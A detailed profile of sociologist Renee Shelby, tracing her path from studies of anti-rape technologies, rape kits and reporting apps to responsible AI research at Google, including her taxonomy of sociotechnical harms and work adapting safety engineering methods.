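# Renee Shelby: from feminist technology studies to responsible AI research at Google

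## Education, fellowships and the move to Google

Renee Shelby is a sociologist of technology at Google. She studies how deployed AI systems harm people, which groups bear most of the harm, and what the companies that build these systems could do differently. Before that, she was an academic who studied the apps, wearable devices, forensic kits and databases that activists, companies and state agencies have promoted as answers to sexual violence.

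Shelby wrote many of her papers alone until about 2022, but her AI papers since then nearly always have several authors, so she shares the credit for them and the responsibility for their claims.

### Georgia State and Georgia Tech

Shelby earned a BA in 2010 and an MA in the sociology of race and urban studies in 2014, both at Georgia State University in Atlanta, according to her CV (Shelby, 2021). Her first journal article, written with A. Hatch, also came out in 2014. It dealt with media portrayals of sexual violence around Megan's Law, the US law that makes information about registered sex offenders public.

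She then moved across the city to the School of History and Sociology at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), on a fellowship that ran from 2014 to 2019. While there, she earned another master's degree. Shelby's *Curriculum Vitae* (2018) gives the year as 2016, but the later CV gives 2017.

Her doctorate was in science and technology studies (STS), which examines how societies shape science and technology and are shaped by them. When STS researchers study a device, they ask who designed it, which users the designers pictured, what the designers thought the problem was, and which other solutions they passed over.

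The field also uses the term "sociotechnical", which recurs in Shelby's later work. It describes whatever arises from a technical system and its social setting together, rather than from either alone. For example, a phone app that shares its owner's location with one chosen contact can protect a student walking home at night or help a controlling partner follow her. Debugging can't find the difference between these cases because the code is the same in both, and only the relationship between the two people differs.

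In *Sociotechnical Harms*, Shelby, Rismani and colleagues (2022) apply the idea to AI. They define harms from algorithmic systems as "adverse lived experiences resulting from a system's deployment and operation in the world", and trace them to the interplay between technical components and power relations in society. They conclude that technical fixes alone cannot remedy such harms and that social and cultural change is also needed, which is awkward for a technology company because it controls its software but has little control over the society around it.

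Readers of Shelby also need the idea of intersectionality, which holds that race, gender, class and other hierarchies act together, so that none can be understood alone. The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term in 1989, writing about Black women whose discrimination claims American courts had split into a race claim and a sex claim, neither of which fitted what had happened to them. In a study of a safety app or an AI model, an average over "women" can therefore hide a failure that falls mostly on some women. Shelby attended a summer school on intersectionality that the African American Policy Forum ran at Columbia Law School in July 2020.

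In 2018 Shelby's dissertation had the working title "Technologies of Sexual Violence", and she expected to finish in 2019. She finished a year later than that, with the title "Designing Justice: Sexual Violence, Technology, and Citizen-Activism". Georgia Tech announced her successful defence on 12 May 2020 in *Congratulations to Dr. Renee Shelby*. Her supervisor was Mary McDonald, with whom she had already written a handbook chapter on feminism and whiteness in sport and leisure. Jennifer Singh and Sherie Randolph of the same school sat on the committee, with Anne Pollock of King's College London and Kathryn Henne of the Australian National University.

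The project is about how prevailing ideas about race, gender and sexuality get into the design of anti-violence technology. A $43,000 Mellon/ACLS Dissertation Completion Fellowship paid for its last year. An article from the project, "Techno-Physical Feminism", won student-paper prizes from a division of the Society for the Study of Social Problems in 2018 and from a section of the American Sociological Association in 2019.

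### Applied work on violence and trafficking

Alongside her doctorate, Shelby worked for organisations that deal directly with violence. She worked longest at youthSpark, a non-governmental organisation (NGO), where she was a "Gender Violence Justice Researcher" from 2015 to 2021, through most of the doctorate and into her first year as a postdoctoral fellow. She also researched gender-based violence and policy at Hunt Alternatives, another NGO, in 2017 and 2018, and in 2020 and 2021 evaluated a policing programme for an institute that works to prevent genocide.

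The largest project was a study of homeless young people in metropolitan Atlanta. The National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US Department of Justice, funded it from 2017 to 2019 to estimate how many homeless and runaway youths had been victims of trafficking. The grant was just under $500,000, assuming the figure in the CV contains a stray digit. Eric Wright led the study and Shelby was a co-principal investigator. It produced a community report in 2019 and an article in the journal *Social Sciences* in 2021, on both labour and sex trafficking. Neither is mainly Shelby's work, since each has ten authors and she is listed last on the report and sixth on the article.

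The Atlanta study, which estimated the prevalence of a crime that victims often have reason to hide, differed somewhat from her other work of the time. A 2019 author's note in ROMchip, a journal of game history, listed her specialities as social theory, feminist theory, the sociology of science and "interpretive qualitative methods", which means close reading, interviews and observation. She returned to estimating prevalence at Google, in a survey that asked members of the public in three countries whether they had suffered abuse through digitally altered sexual images.

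Shelby also had some part in state policy. In April 2018 she gave a keynote talk to a statewide task force on human trafficking run by Georgia's Criminal Justice Coordinating Council. She served on one of its committees that year and chaired one in 2019. In the same period she was writing critically about forensic technology and the criminal legal system. When she criticised police-centred responses to sexual violence, she had already worked with the agencies concerned. In 2020 and 2021 she tutored in Northwestern University's prison education programme.

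### Northwestern, and the link with Kathryn Henne

Northwestern University had offered Shelby a postdoctoral fellowship before she finished her doctorate. Georgia Tech's *Renee Shelby Selected as Postdoctoral Fellow* (2020) reported in March that she would spend two years at Northwestern from September, mentored by Steven Epstein, chair of sociology, and Laura Beth Nielsen, director of legal studies. The fellowship belonged to the Sexualities Project at Northwestern (SPAN), which funds social research on sexuality. IHLIA's *Postdoctoral Fellowship in Sexuality Studies (Social Scientific Approaches)*, a copy of the call for applications, gives the term as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2022.

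Shelby held the fellowship jointly in the sociology department and the Center for Legal Studies. She taught one course on sexuality, technoscience and the law and another on gender-based violence and the "carceral state", a term for government that relies on police, prosecution and prison. She planned to turn her dissertation into a book, and an $8,000 grant from the American Sociological Association supported further research on the project. By June 2021 she had several articles from it out or on the way, but her CV listed no book.

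At the same time, she was a visiting fellow from 2020 to 2023 at the Justice and Technoscience Lab (JusTech) of the Australian National University in Canberra. Kathryn Henne leads the lab and directs RegNet, the university's School of Regulation and Global Governance. She previously held a Canada Research Chair at the University of Waterloo. According to the Australian National University, Henne studies the role of science and technology in governing health, welfare and public safety, and has published on subjects including automated decision-making and data governance.

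Henne connects the two halves of Shelby's career. She was on Shelby's dissertation committee by September 2018 and co-edited the 2020 handbook of public criminology in which Shelby published a chapter on design and sexual violence interventions. In 2021 the two of them and Jenna Harb, also of the Australian National University, wrote a journal article on anti-violence apps and a short piece for the news site The Conversation, headlined "Apps Against Sexual Abuse Have Been Tried Before. They Don't Work." In 2022 Henne was the third of eleven authors on *Sociotechnical Harms*, most of whom worked at Google.

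### When she joined Google

Google has not published a starting date for Shelby, but several documents help narrow it down. Her CV of June 2021 does not mention the company. Internet Policy Review's *News and Research articles on Race* lists her article with Harb and Henne, dated 7 December 2021, and gives her affiliation as Northwestern. This does not establish that she was still there in December, because the article was already in production in June and authors often keep the affiliation they had when they did the work.

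Shelby had joined Google by June 2022, when *Terms-we-Serve-with* (Rakova, Ma and Shelby, 2022) listed her position as "Google, Senior Responsible Innovation Researcher". She therefore started between mid-2021 and June 2022, probably towards the end of that period, and before her term at Northwestern was due to end. The October 2022 version of *Sociotechnical Harms* lists both Google and JusTech as her affiliations, so she kept the Australian fellowship after the move.

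Shelby does not seem to have explained in print why she left university research. The move is less surprising given that her work already covered AI and data. Her 2021 CV listed "AI and Emerging Technologies" and "Critical Data Studies" among her research areas, and her author biography in The Conversation, published during her fellowship, mentioned publications on "AI and data governance".

The first paper to list her new job is a short manifesto against "coercive terms-of-service", the contracts that people accept without reading, which makes it a curious paper for a Google employee to sign. She wrote it with Bogdana Rakova of the Mozilla Foundation and Megan Ma of Stanford Law School, as equal contributors. They want companies to replace these contracts with agreements that affected communities help to draft, and to reward the communities for the work. The agreements would also specify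 when a company must withdraw a machine-learning model. Outsiders would use open-source tools to check that the company was complying, and disputes would go to mediation centered on apology instead of to court.

Rakova and colleagues apply their proposal to MetaForest, an imaginary firm that restores ecosystems with drones and machine learning and cannot change its agreement until local people have approved the change at a workshop. The example makes the proposal clear, but because the firm is invented, it gives no evidence that a real company would accept it. The paper does show that Shelby kept publishing arguments about the power of technology companies after joining one.

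### Responsible AI at Google

Responsible AI is the research and company practice of finding and reducing the harms of AI systems. Its methods include statistical tests, software toolkits, audits and impact assessments, in which a team tries to work out before a launch whom a system might harm and how. When Shelby arrived at Google, several groups in different parts of the company did this kind of work.

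Her job title matches the name of a Google team, Responsible Innovation, so she presumably belonged to it. Jen Gennai set up the team in 2018 to put Google's AI Principles into practice. These are public commitments, including one to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias. According to Google's *Jen Gennai, Director of Responsible Innovation*, the team's specialists in ethics, human rights, user research and racial justice worked with product and engineering teams to check that what those teams built followed the principles. This was closer to internal review than to academic research. The team also began outside the research division. Google Research's *Shannon Vallor*, a profile of an ethicist who joined the team as a visiting researcher in December 2018, places it in Global Affairs.

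In October 2022, *Sociotechnical Harms* listed Shelby under "Google" and four of her co-authors under "Google Research", which may reflect a difference in where they worked. By April 2023 she had moved to a Google Research team called Technology, AI, Society and Culture (TASC). In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Wilcox (2023) names her among fifteen colleagues on the team and describes their backgrounds as ranging from computer science to social science, digital media and urban science.

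TASC studied how AI systems affect particular communities and tried to involve those communities in building and testing the systems. It also made tools for developers, including the Data Cards Playbook, a set of methods for documenting the essential facts about a dataset and the uses it suits. Other work covered how to record the way people label training data and what to do when they disagree. This work was familiar to Shelby, a sociologist used to asking whose judgement is built into a device.

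A sister team, the Impact Lab, examined the social and human rights effects of AI. Its members included Andrew Smart, one of Shelby's regular co-authors, but not Shelby herself. In *Responsible AI at Google Research*, Smith-Loud (2023) names the Australian National University and McGill University, the two universities that appear on *Sociotechnical Harms*, among the lab's research partners. Google wrote both team descriptions and did not state in either how often the research changed a product.

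### Her present role

Shelby was still publishing from Google in 2026. Her Google Research page lists papers from that year on AI-generated sexual images, the quality of language models' safety advice, and social workers who design their own tests of AI. The page has no job title, team or biography.

Her recent papers add little detail about her current position. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (Díaz, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) lists her affiliation only as Google Research in the United States. Two of her three co-authors on that paper, Mark Díaz and Eric Corbett, were with her on TASC in 2023, and the third is Smart, so she still works with people from the same teams. It is unclear whether TASC still exists under that name. The only job title for her that seems to be in print dates from June 2022 and is too old to rely on.

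## Studies of anti-rape and anti-violence technology

### The dissertation

In "Designing Justice", the dissertation she defended in 2020, Shelby follows a sexual assault case through the legal system and examines the technology used at each stage. Activists, inventors and officials have introduced devices to stop an attack, report it, collect evidence of it and supervise the person convicted. Shelby calls all of these anti-violence technologies and argues that they are turning a legal response to sexual violence into a "techno-legal" one. She used archival, narrative and scientific sources, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2019).

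Georgia Tech's *PhD Defense by Renee Shelby* (2020) outlines the chapters of her dissertation. Chapter 1 briefly traces the social and legal effects of the technology. Chapter 2 covers rape-prevention products that survivors invented between 1970 and 2019. The products' advertising promises a future without sexual violence, but in Shelby's reading it treats that violence as a matter of gender alone.

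Chapter 3 covers three reporting platforms. Callisto and JDoe store users' records of assaults and look for cases where two people named the same perpetrator. Spot is a chatbot that interviews employees about harassment and writes up a report. Shelby was fairly hopeful about these platforms. She argued that designers could use algorithms to hold institutions accountable and counter rape myths, which are false beliefs that excuse rapists or blame their victims.

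She was more critical of sexual assault exam kits, the subject of chapter 4. The state expects survivors to submit to a forensic examination, and in her view this makes them responsible for putting right a crime someone else committed. In chapter 5, on electronic monitors, Shelby traces how officials spread gendered and racialised stories about the "sex offender" while the prison system grew, and how monitoring then reached young people whose path to custody began with abuse.

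The dissertation also warns activists about "criminal justice symbiosis". Activists who want courts to take rape seriously tend to build tools that produce evidence courts accept, such as dated reports and DNA samples. They thereby help decide what police count as knowledge about rape, and they strengthen tough-on-crime politicians. Even activists who distrust the police can have these effects, because tools built to win convictions depend on prosecution.

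### Safety without the police

Shelby returned to prevention products in "Technology, Sexual Violence, and Power-Evasive Politics" (*Science, Technology, & Human Values*, 2021). Its central concept is the sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and publicly performed vision of the desirable future that a technology will bring. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim defined the term in 2009. An imaginary affects what people think it is possible and right to do about a problem. Companies and activists, as well as governments, have imaginaries.

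For the article, Shelby assembled 535 items from 2010 to 2020, including the products themselves, websites, advertisements, television placements, news stories, blog posts, talks and interviews with inventors. She found them through targeted web searches and through Google Alerts from January 2016 to December 2019. She used the Internet Archive to recover web pages that companies had since changed. Seven products received notably more news coverage than the rest.

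| Product | Intended function | Founders | Items reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undercover Colors (SipChip) | Tests a drink for "date-rape" drugs | Four men, students | 112 |
| Revolar | Panic button that alerts chosen contacts | Two women, schoolteachers | 84 |
| ROAR (AlwaysOn, Athena) | Location-linked safety alarm | One woman, entrepreneur | 56 |
| Nimb | Ring with a panic button | Two men, engineers | 53 |
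| KnoNap | Napkin that changes colour if a drink contains certain drugs | One woman, undergraduate | 37 |
| Intrepid | Sticker that detects forced removal of underwear and texts the wearer's location | One woman, graduate student | 33 |
| Invi Bracelet | Releases a strong odour | One man, graduate student | 22 |

These counts add up to 397, so the other 138 items presumably deal with the market in general or with several products at once.

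Shelby left out smartphone apps because she wanted technologies whose sole purpose was to prevent violence, and she thought an app did little to change what a phone already does. The distinction is less clear than it sounds, since a panic button that texts a friend does much the same job as a safety app.

Shelby coded the material by theme in ATLAS.ti, a program for qualitative analysis, and looked especially for where gender was present and where race and other hierarchies were absent. A researcher who expects an absence will usually find one, but the companies had linked their statistics to sources, so Shelby could compare what they quoted with what they left out.

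ROAR's website, for example, gave four figures about women in general, including that a third experience violence from a partner, though the research behind them had separate findings for Native American, Latina, Asian American and queer Black women. KnoNap and Undercover Colors linked to a study in which 21% of transgender, genderqueer and nonconforming students had been sexually assaulted, compared with 18% of other female students and 4% of other male students. Neither company included that comparison when it described the risk itself. Of the seven, only the Invi Bracelet's makers discussed how different hierarchies combine to make some people more vulnerable.

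Shelby considers the omission intentional and suggests that the companies wanted the widest possible customer base. The links alone don't prove intent, since a start-up can cite a report without reading all of it. Her better evidence comes from interviews with the founders. ROAR's Yasmine Mustafa described working in low-wage jobs as an undocumented immigrant, and Revolar's Andrea Perdomo spoke of facing bias as a young Latina. Both knew that such experiences mattered, but their products' marketing hardly mentioned them.

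Unlike many earlier critics, Shelby also saw promise in these products. Most of the alarms alert friends or relatives instead of the police, and several inventors cited the poor treatment of victims by police and courts as the reason. Nimb's founder said he had the idea after a friend was assaulted and stabbed near a police station. Shelby calls this an "abolitionist sensibility". Abolitionists in this sense want to replace policing and prison with other ways of preventing and repairing harm.

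Shelby thinks the sensibility is fragile. The inventors complain that the police are unreliable, but they do not discuss police violence against Black, Indigenous or immigrant women. A company that objects only to the police being slow has no principled reason not to partner with a faster force. Shelby uses the scholar Mimi Kim's term "carceral creep" for the way police and prosecutors gradually come to dominate a feminist movement that began without them. Location tracking adds a risk of surveillance, and the price excludes many poor women. Revolar's button cost $39.99, and Nimb charged $29.95 a month.

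The argument about policing is a forecast, because Shelby doesn't document any of the seven companies making such a move. Some of her material also suggests the break with criminal law was never complete. She quotes a *Forbes* journalist who welcomed the technology partly because it could give victims a video witness, which is mainly useful to someone who wants a prosecution.

The best-known comparison is a 2018 study by the media scholars Rena Bivens and Amy Adele Hasinoff, who examined 215 anti-rape apps and 807 of their features. Most of the apps reinforced the myth that rapists are usually strangers, the myth that potential victims are responsible for preventing rape, or both. Their sample is much larger than Shelby's, and their count of features is easier to check than her reading of advertisements. Shelby adds questions about race and policing. She excluded apps, so the two studies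 support each other but cover different products.

Neither study shows what happened when people used the tools. A researcher can learn from documents what a company promised, which customers it had in mind and which facts it omitted, but not whether the alerts arrived, whether the friends who received them called the police anyway, or whether assaults became less common. White and McMillan's *Innovating the problem away?* has the same limitation, because it assessed the benefits and dangers of such devices from the websites that promoted them. An Oxford thesis, *Sociotechnical imaginaries of safety and reporting technologies in US higher education*, applies the same concept more widely, to the students and administrators who use campus reporting systems as well as the vendors who sell them.

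Shelby had discussed the cruder devices that preceded the products of the 2010s in "Techno-Physical Feminism" (2019). American inventors began patenting wearable anti-rape devices in the 1970s. They designed locking or cut-proof underwear, and female condoms with teeth that would fasten onto an attacker. The teeth were meant to punish him immediately and help identify him later. None of these devices sold well.

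### Rape kits

A rape kit is also meant to identify an attacker from physical traces, but hospitals and police control it. It contains swabs, containers and instructions that a nurse or doctor uses to collect evidence from a victim's body and clothes. Shelby (2020), in *Whose rape kit?*, examined the Vitullo Kit, an early American version. She covered 1973 to 1987, when the kit's form and use became settled, according to Georgia Tech's *Renee Shelby Publishes Article in Theoretical Criminology* (2019).

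The kit is named after a man, but Shelby found that it was largely the work of grassroots feminists. The Vice site Broadly, which interviewed her, named the two main figures as Marty Goddard, a victim advocate in Chicago, and Cynthia Porter Erie, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois at Chicago.

The article's subtitle refers to "positivist criminology", which treats crime as something to explain and control by scientific methods, and "protocol feminism", which tries to change what professionals do by changing their standard procedures. Although advocates could not make a detective believe a victim, they could press hospitals to collect evidence the same way every time, so that a laboratory result would support her account.

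But the standard procedure reflected assumptions about who gets raped and where. Shelby told Broadly that the kit's creators had assumed that survivors were women and that rape happened in public, rather than on dates or between partners. Forensic identification is also least useful in the cases they overlooked, since a man the victim knows can admit to sex and claim she consented.

Bunk's *The Frustrated Promise of the Rape Kit* credits Goddard's kit with countless arrests, guilty pleas and convictions, and notes that DNA from kits has cleared innocent people. *Why Police “Couldn't or Wouldn't” Submit Sexual Assault Kits* (2024) adds that matches between cases can reveal serial offenders, although police in many places have left thousands of kits untested. These benefits are compatible with Shelby's criticism, because a kit can help convict a rapist and still put a heavy burden on the person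 examined.

Shelby also studied one attempt to deal with the untested kits, a statewide tracking system that lets survivors, officials and the public follow a kit from distribution to storage. Idaho became the first state to fully implement one in 2017, and by 2020 five other jurisdictions had adopted its open-source software. For *Independent Oversight, Data Governance and the Temporal Construction of Forensic Evidence* (2021), Shelby analysed three state laws, legislative hearings, annual reports, protocols and a decade of media coverage. She found that concern about delay had shaped the system more than victims' rights had.

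In her view, treating the backlog as a problem of slow paperwork hid the sexist and racist beliefs that had long influenced which evidence the police processed. But she acknowledges that fixed rules leave less room for such beliefs. The system also steadily sends samples to CODIS, the national DNA database. The system is a good example of what she meant by symbiosis, because reformers set out to supervise the police and ended up improving the flow of police data.

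### Apps and #MeToo bots

Reporting apps spread after the Obama administration's 2011 Apps Against Abuse competition, and again after the #MeToo movement of 2017. XYZ's *Victim blaming meets technological objectivity* reports that more than 120 American colleges and universities have mobile reporting platforms.

In 2021 Shelby published two papers on these tools with Jenna Harb and Kathryn Henne. The first, *Whiteness in and through data protection*, applies a scheme that Crenshaw developed for intersectionality to data protection. The scheme separates the institutions people depend on (structural), the movements that claim to represent them (political) and the images of them that circulate (representational). "Whiteness" here means treating white people's experience as the unmarked norm. In *Feminist data protection*, the special issue's editors, Theilen, Baur and colleagues, interpreted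 the paper as arguing that feminist data protection has to dismantle that norm.

The second paper, *The Datafication of #MeToo* by Henne, Shelby and Harb, covers Callisto and Spot in more detail. They analysed 273 articles, 15 videos and podcasts, and the platforms' policies and marketing. They also went through the apps step by step where they could. Spot is sold only to organisations, so they relied on the company's videos for that app.

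They use the theory of racial capitalism, which holds that racism is part of how capitalism produces value. They argue that survivors supply the data while the platforms and their partners own and profit from it. Spot, for instance, could record a user's gender but not her race, which they read as treating every user as white by default. Callisto's illustrations featured Black and Brown people, but its design did little to address their particular experiences of violence. A co-founder of Spot, who had trained police interviewers, promoted the chatbot's use of similar techniques.

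This view of Callisto and Spot is much more critical than the one in Shelby's dissertation a year earlier, which used them as examples of what careful design could achieve. The later paper has more detail about contracts and data flows, but some of its criticism is open to question. Henne and colleagues present it as extraction that Callisto may keep a user's entry after she closes her account, but its matching system can't connect two victims' entries made years apart unless it has kept the first one. Callisto also encrypts entries so that its staff can't read them without permission. The paper's clearest examples of data sharing involve website visits and an email service, not users' descriptions of assaults.

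The researchers' claims about results are better supported. Callisto advertised that survivors who visited its site were six times more likely to report, but the researchers found no public evidence that institutions had acted effectively on reports from either platform. The headline on their piece in The Conversation, that such apps "don't work", goes further than this lack of evidence supports.

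*A design justice approach to developing digital tools for addressing gender-based violence*, written by the developers of a feminist chatbot about image-based sexual abuse, accepts that digital tools have limitations. It argues that they may still help victims to make decisions, take safety measures and feel better, provided that designers apply feminist principles from the first design through to evaluation. Shelby's co-authored papers don't rule this out, since they did not measure how users fared.

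### Terms-we-Serve-with

One complaint about reporting apps concerned consent. If an employer makes Spot its official channel for harassment reports, employees have to accept the terms of service or give up that channel. Terms-we-Serve-with, a proposal by Shelby, Bogdana Rakova and Megan Ma for jointly written user agreements, addresses this kind of problem. Shelby had previously analysed other people's imaginaries, but she helped write this one, which Rakova and colleagues call "a provocation and a speculative imaginary".

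The June 2022 manifesto relied on an invented company. In a longer version for the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2023, Rakova and colleagues added a workshop with a real company and revised the framework's five dimensions.

The first dimension, co-constitution, keeps the manifesto's idea of paid, joint drafting. The argument for it comes from contract law, where each side should know what it gives and what it gets. Users know they get an app but seldom know what they give up, and on some websites just visiting counts as agreement. Rakova and colleagues cite an experiment by the legal scholar Zev Eigen in which people who could change even one term of a contract engaged with it and negotiated.

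The second, addressing friction, is for companies to bring out disagreements and likely failures before people get hurt, instead of relying on clauses that protect the company from liability. Companies can also add friction, such as a prompt that slows users down before they agree to something.

The third dimension is refusal, which replaces the "veto power" of 2022. A user should be able to withdraw consent at any time, and a community should be able to refuse collectively and look for an alternative. The paper suggests community-led audits and rewards for people who find faults.

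The fourth is complaint, in which users would use open-source tools to report harm to trusted third parties outside the company. The agreement would set out in advance how the company must respond. In the manifesto, the fourth was "verification", which used contracts written in computer code to check compliance automatically.

Finally, disclosure-centred mediation would require a company to reveal what went wrong, take responsibility and apologise. It is modelled on responses to medical errors, after which patients often want an explanation and an apology. The 2023 paper is more cautious than the manifesto on this point, conceding that justice also needs money, laws and institutions that prevent the harm from happening again.

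The workshop partner was Kwanele, a South African start-up that helps women and children report gender-based violence and get it prosecuted. It was developing a chatbot to explain the law, guide users through a report and talk with them as a therapist might. Fifteen experts took part online, including Kwanele staff, academics, policymakers and people from civil society. They split into five groups, one for each dimension, and talked for an hour.

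They suggested realistic scenarios in place of a yes-or-no consent button, clear routes for escalating a harm, and a complaints process that confirms receipt and follows up. They also asked for a compassionate interface and better communication between product teams and the frontline workers who read the reports.

Rakova and colleagues write that Kwanele has taken steps towards putting the ideas into practice, but don't describe the steps or any effect on users. They recruited the participants through a Mozilla working group on trustworthy AI, and don't list survivors who would use the chatbot as a separate group. They also don't return to the warning in Shelby's dissertation about tools that tie activists to prosecution, although prosecution is one of Kwanele's stated aims.

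## The taxonomy of harms and the work on safety engineering

The agreements that Shelby proposed with Rakova and Ma would commit a company to act when its software hurts someone. To write one, the company's staff need some idea of which harms to expect and who is likely to suffer them. Shelby has worked on that problem since 2022, mostly with Shalaleh Rismani and AJung Moon of McGill University in Montreal, and Negar Rostamzadeh and Andrew Smart of Google Research.

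Shelby is the first author of the group's taxonomy of harms, and Rismani is the first author of its papers on safety engineering and measurement. Rismani was also a part-time intern at Google Research. Moon and Rostamzadeh shared senior authorship of a study of text-to-image models. Smart worked on that study, the taxonomy and a set of interviews, but not on the 2025 measurement papers.

In *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), Rismani, Shelby and colleagues list their backgrounds only as a group, naming machine learning, mechanical engineering, robotics, human-robot interaction, cognitive science and cybersecurity alongside Shelby's fields, sociology and STS. Presumably the engineers contributed methods for tracing how a system fails, and Shelby contributed questions about what counts as harm and to whom.

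### How they made the taxonomy

Lists of AI harms already existed in 2022, but most covered one kind of model, one setting such as social media, or one kind of failure. Someone responsible for a product with several models had to combine these lists. Shelby and colleagues tried to make a single list through a scoping review, a structured search that maps what a literature covers without pooling its results.

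Shelby and her colleagues searched a large database of computing research for eight phrases, including "algorithmic harm", "data harm" and "allocative harm". This produced 118 papers, 85 without duplicates. They found 125 more sources by following citations and searching the output of NGOs and professional bodies. They then dropped 38 sources from the combined set that were off topic or unavailable in full, which left 172.

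Two researchers read the sources and recorded how each defined harm, adding a new code for each new kind of harm. The team then merged codes that meant the same thing, such as "physical harm" and "physical injury", and grouped the rest, usually under the term the literature used most. They repeated the grouping three times. They also asked product managers, software engineers, user researchers, ethicists and social scientists to try the list on real or imagined projects.

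The result has five categories and 20 sub-types.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Representational | A system reproduces unjust beliefs about a social group | A search for "unprofessional hairstyles" returns a disproportionate number of pictures of Black women |
| Allocative | A system withholds resources or opportunities from a marginalised group | Recruitment software ranks men's CVs above other people's |
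| Quality-of-service | A system works worse for some groups | Speech recognition makes about 35 errors per 100 words for Black speakers and 19 for white speakers |
| Interpersonal | A system damages relations between people, or a person's sense of agency | A man uses a car's app to track his former partner |
| Societal | Systems damage knowledge, culture, politics, the economy or the environment | Bots spread propaganda and sway votes |

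The first three categories have a firmer basis than the other two. Researchers already agreed broadly on what they meant, and the team began with only 14, 11 and 10 codes for them. The interpersonal and societal categories emerged during the sorting and covered 66 and 68 codes, about four-fifths of the total. They look rather like catch-alls for whatever the established terms did not cover. The agreement on the first three is also slightly less impressive than it seems, because the search phrases included "representational harm" and "allocative harm" and so were bound to find researchers who used those terms.

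### One app and five categories

An app that turns an ordinary photograph of a real person into a sexual image illustrates how the categories work, although Shelby and her co-authors did not sort the example this way.

The main harm is interpersonal. The person in the picture has lost control over it, and an abuser can use it to threaten or humiliate her. If the app's makers build and advertise it for use on women, they also cause representational harm by presenting women as less deserving of respect. If enough people use such apps, the harm becomes societal. Shelby and colleagues count normalising non-consensual sexual activity as a cultural harm.

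The remaining two categories, allocative and quality-of-service harm, fit less well. A teacher who loses her job over a fake image has lost income, but through her employer's decision, and allocative harm usually concerns what an algorithm gives or withholds. An app that worked equally well on every skin tone would do better on a quality-of-service test but create more victims. Quality-of-service harm applies better to the tools around the app, such as a social media company's detector. If the detector misses more fakes of darker-skinned women, those women have to find and report more of the images themselves, which the taxonomy classes as "increased labor".

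### What Shelby's earlier field contributed

The taxonomy classes "technology-facilitated violence", the use of a system's features for harassment or abuse, as a type of interpersonal harm. It covers stalking, threatening to release sexual images, publishing private details and controlling a partner through household devices. Shelby had earlier studied products that inventors sold as protection against violence, whereas this sub-type concerns ordinary products that are used to commit it.

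In the table's car example, a woman's controlling boyfriend began to turn up wherever she was after she left him. One day her air conditioning shut off as she drove. She thought it was broken until customer support found a second person connected to the car's app.

Shelby and colleagues also use feminist standpoint theory, which holds that what people know depends partly on their position in society. People at the bottom of a hierarchy therefore often notice things that people at the top miss. The team applied this by describing harms in the words of marginalised people where it could. The section on speech recognition, for instance, quotes speakers who change how they talk so that the software will recognise their speech.

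But the team drew these perspectives from published research. The people it consulted directly were product staff, engineers, researchers and ethicists, who are more likely to build or assess a system than to be harmed by it. Standpoint theory therefore influenced how the team reported the literature more than whom it consulted.

### Limits and later use

Shelby and her co-authors acknowledge most of the taxonomy's limits. Their sources are mainly academic, in English and Western in outlook, and they did not survey the work of community campaigners. Their search for sources ended in July 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. They also worry that a team that has checked every item on the list may stop looking for other harms. They warn against treating the taxonomy as final or using it alone to judge how harmful a system is overall.

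Another problem with applying the taxonomy is that its categories overlap. "Alienation" is a representational harm when an image-tagging system ignores the relevance of someone's social group, and a quality-of-service harm when a voice assistant fails to understand a user. Shelby and her co-authors accept such grey areas and advise people to consider several categories at once, which is sensible in a discussion but makes it difficult to count harms.

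The other problem is that the taxonomy provides terms for harms but no instructions for finding, ranking or controlling them. Shelby and colleagues omit these deliberately and leave organisations to fit the terms into whatever process they have. A product team can learn from the taxonomy that a photo app might enable abuse, but not how likely that is or which design decision to change.

The group has since used the taxonomy in its own work. One of the researchers presented it to artists in workshops on image generators, and in 2025 Rismani and others used it to classify nearly 800 tests of AI systems. These uses show that the taxonomy works for people who know it well, but they provide little evidence about whether two people new to it would classify the same harm in the same way.

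### Two methods from safety engineering

For a procedure, the group turned to engineers who work on cars, aircraft and nuclear plants. Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) breaks a system or process into pieces and asks how each could fail. In Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, the steps are:

1. List what each component, or each step of a process, has to do.
2. List the ways in which it could fail to do so, called failure modes.
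3. Describe the effect of each failure and score its severity from 1 to 10.
4. Identify the cause and score how likely it is, again from 1 to 10.
5. Identify how someone would notice the failure, and score detection from 1 (very likely to notice) to 10 (very unlikely).
6. Multiply the three scores to get a Risk Priority Number, and plan remedies for the highest numbers first.

The 2022 interview paper gives the detection scale backwards, which would make hidden failures look safer than obvious ones, but the 2023 paper gives it correctly.

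Multiplying the scores can give a failure of the highest severity the same total as a nuisance. The first might score 10, 2 and 2 and the second 2, 5 and 4, and both would get 40 points. The scores are also hard to choose for social harms. One research scientist told Rismani that a concern might be 10% or 90% likely and that there was often no way to know. If the likelihood score could be anything from 1 to 9, the total could vary ninefold.

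System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) doesn't estimate likelihood. It starts from the idea that a system can cause harm even when none of its parts is broken, because the parts interact badly. It has four steps:

1. Ask who has a stake in the system and what they value, then define the losses to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, meaning which people, teams or programs control what, by which actions, and what feedback they get.
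3. For each control action, ask how it could be unsafe if someone omits it, gets it wrong or takes it at the wrong time.
4. Work out what could bring that about, such as missing feedback or a mistaken picture of the system.

### What practitioners thought

Between June and August 2022, Rismani interviewed 30 people, from six companies, whose work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers and two were engineers. She first asked each person how they worked. Then she explained each method in about five minutes, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA, and discussed it with them for another ten. She alternated the order of the two methods from one interview to the next.

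Their existing practice was rather improvised. Some defined risk as harm to users or marginalised groups, others as a breach of the company's AI principles, and a few as a violation of human rights. People from four of the six companies described formal ethics reviews, but a team in a hurry can skip a review if it is optional. An ethics analyst said that the job was "not revenue generating work" and could delay a launch. Staff who found a problem often had no power to make the product team fix it.

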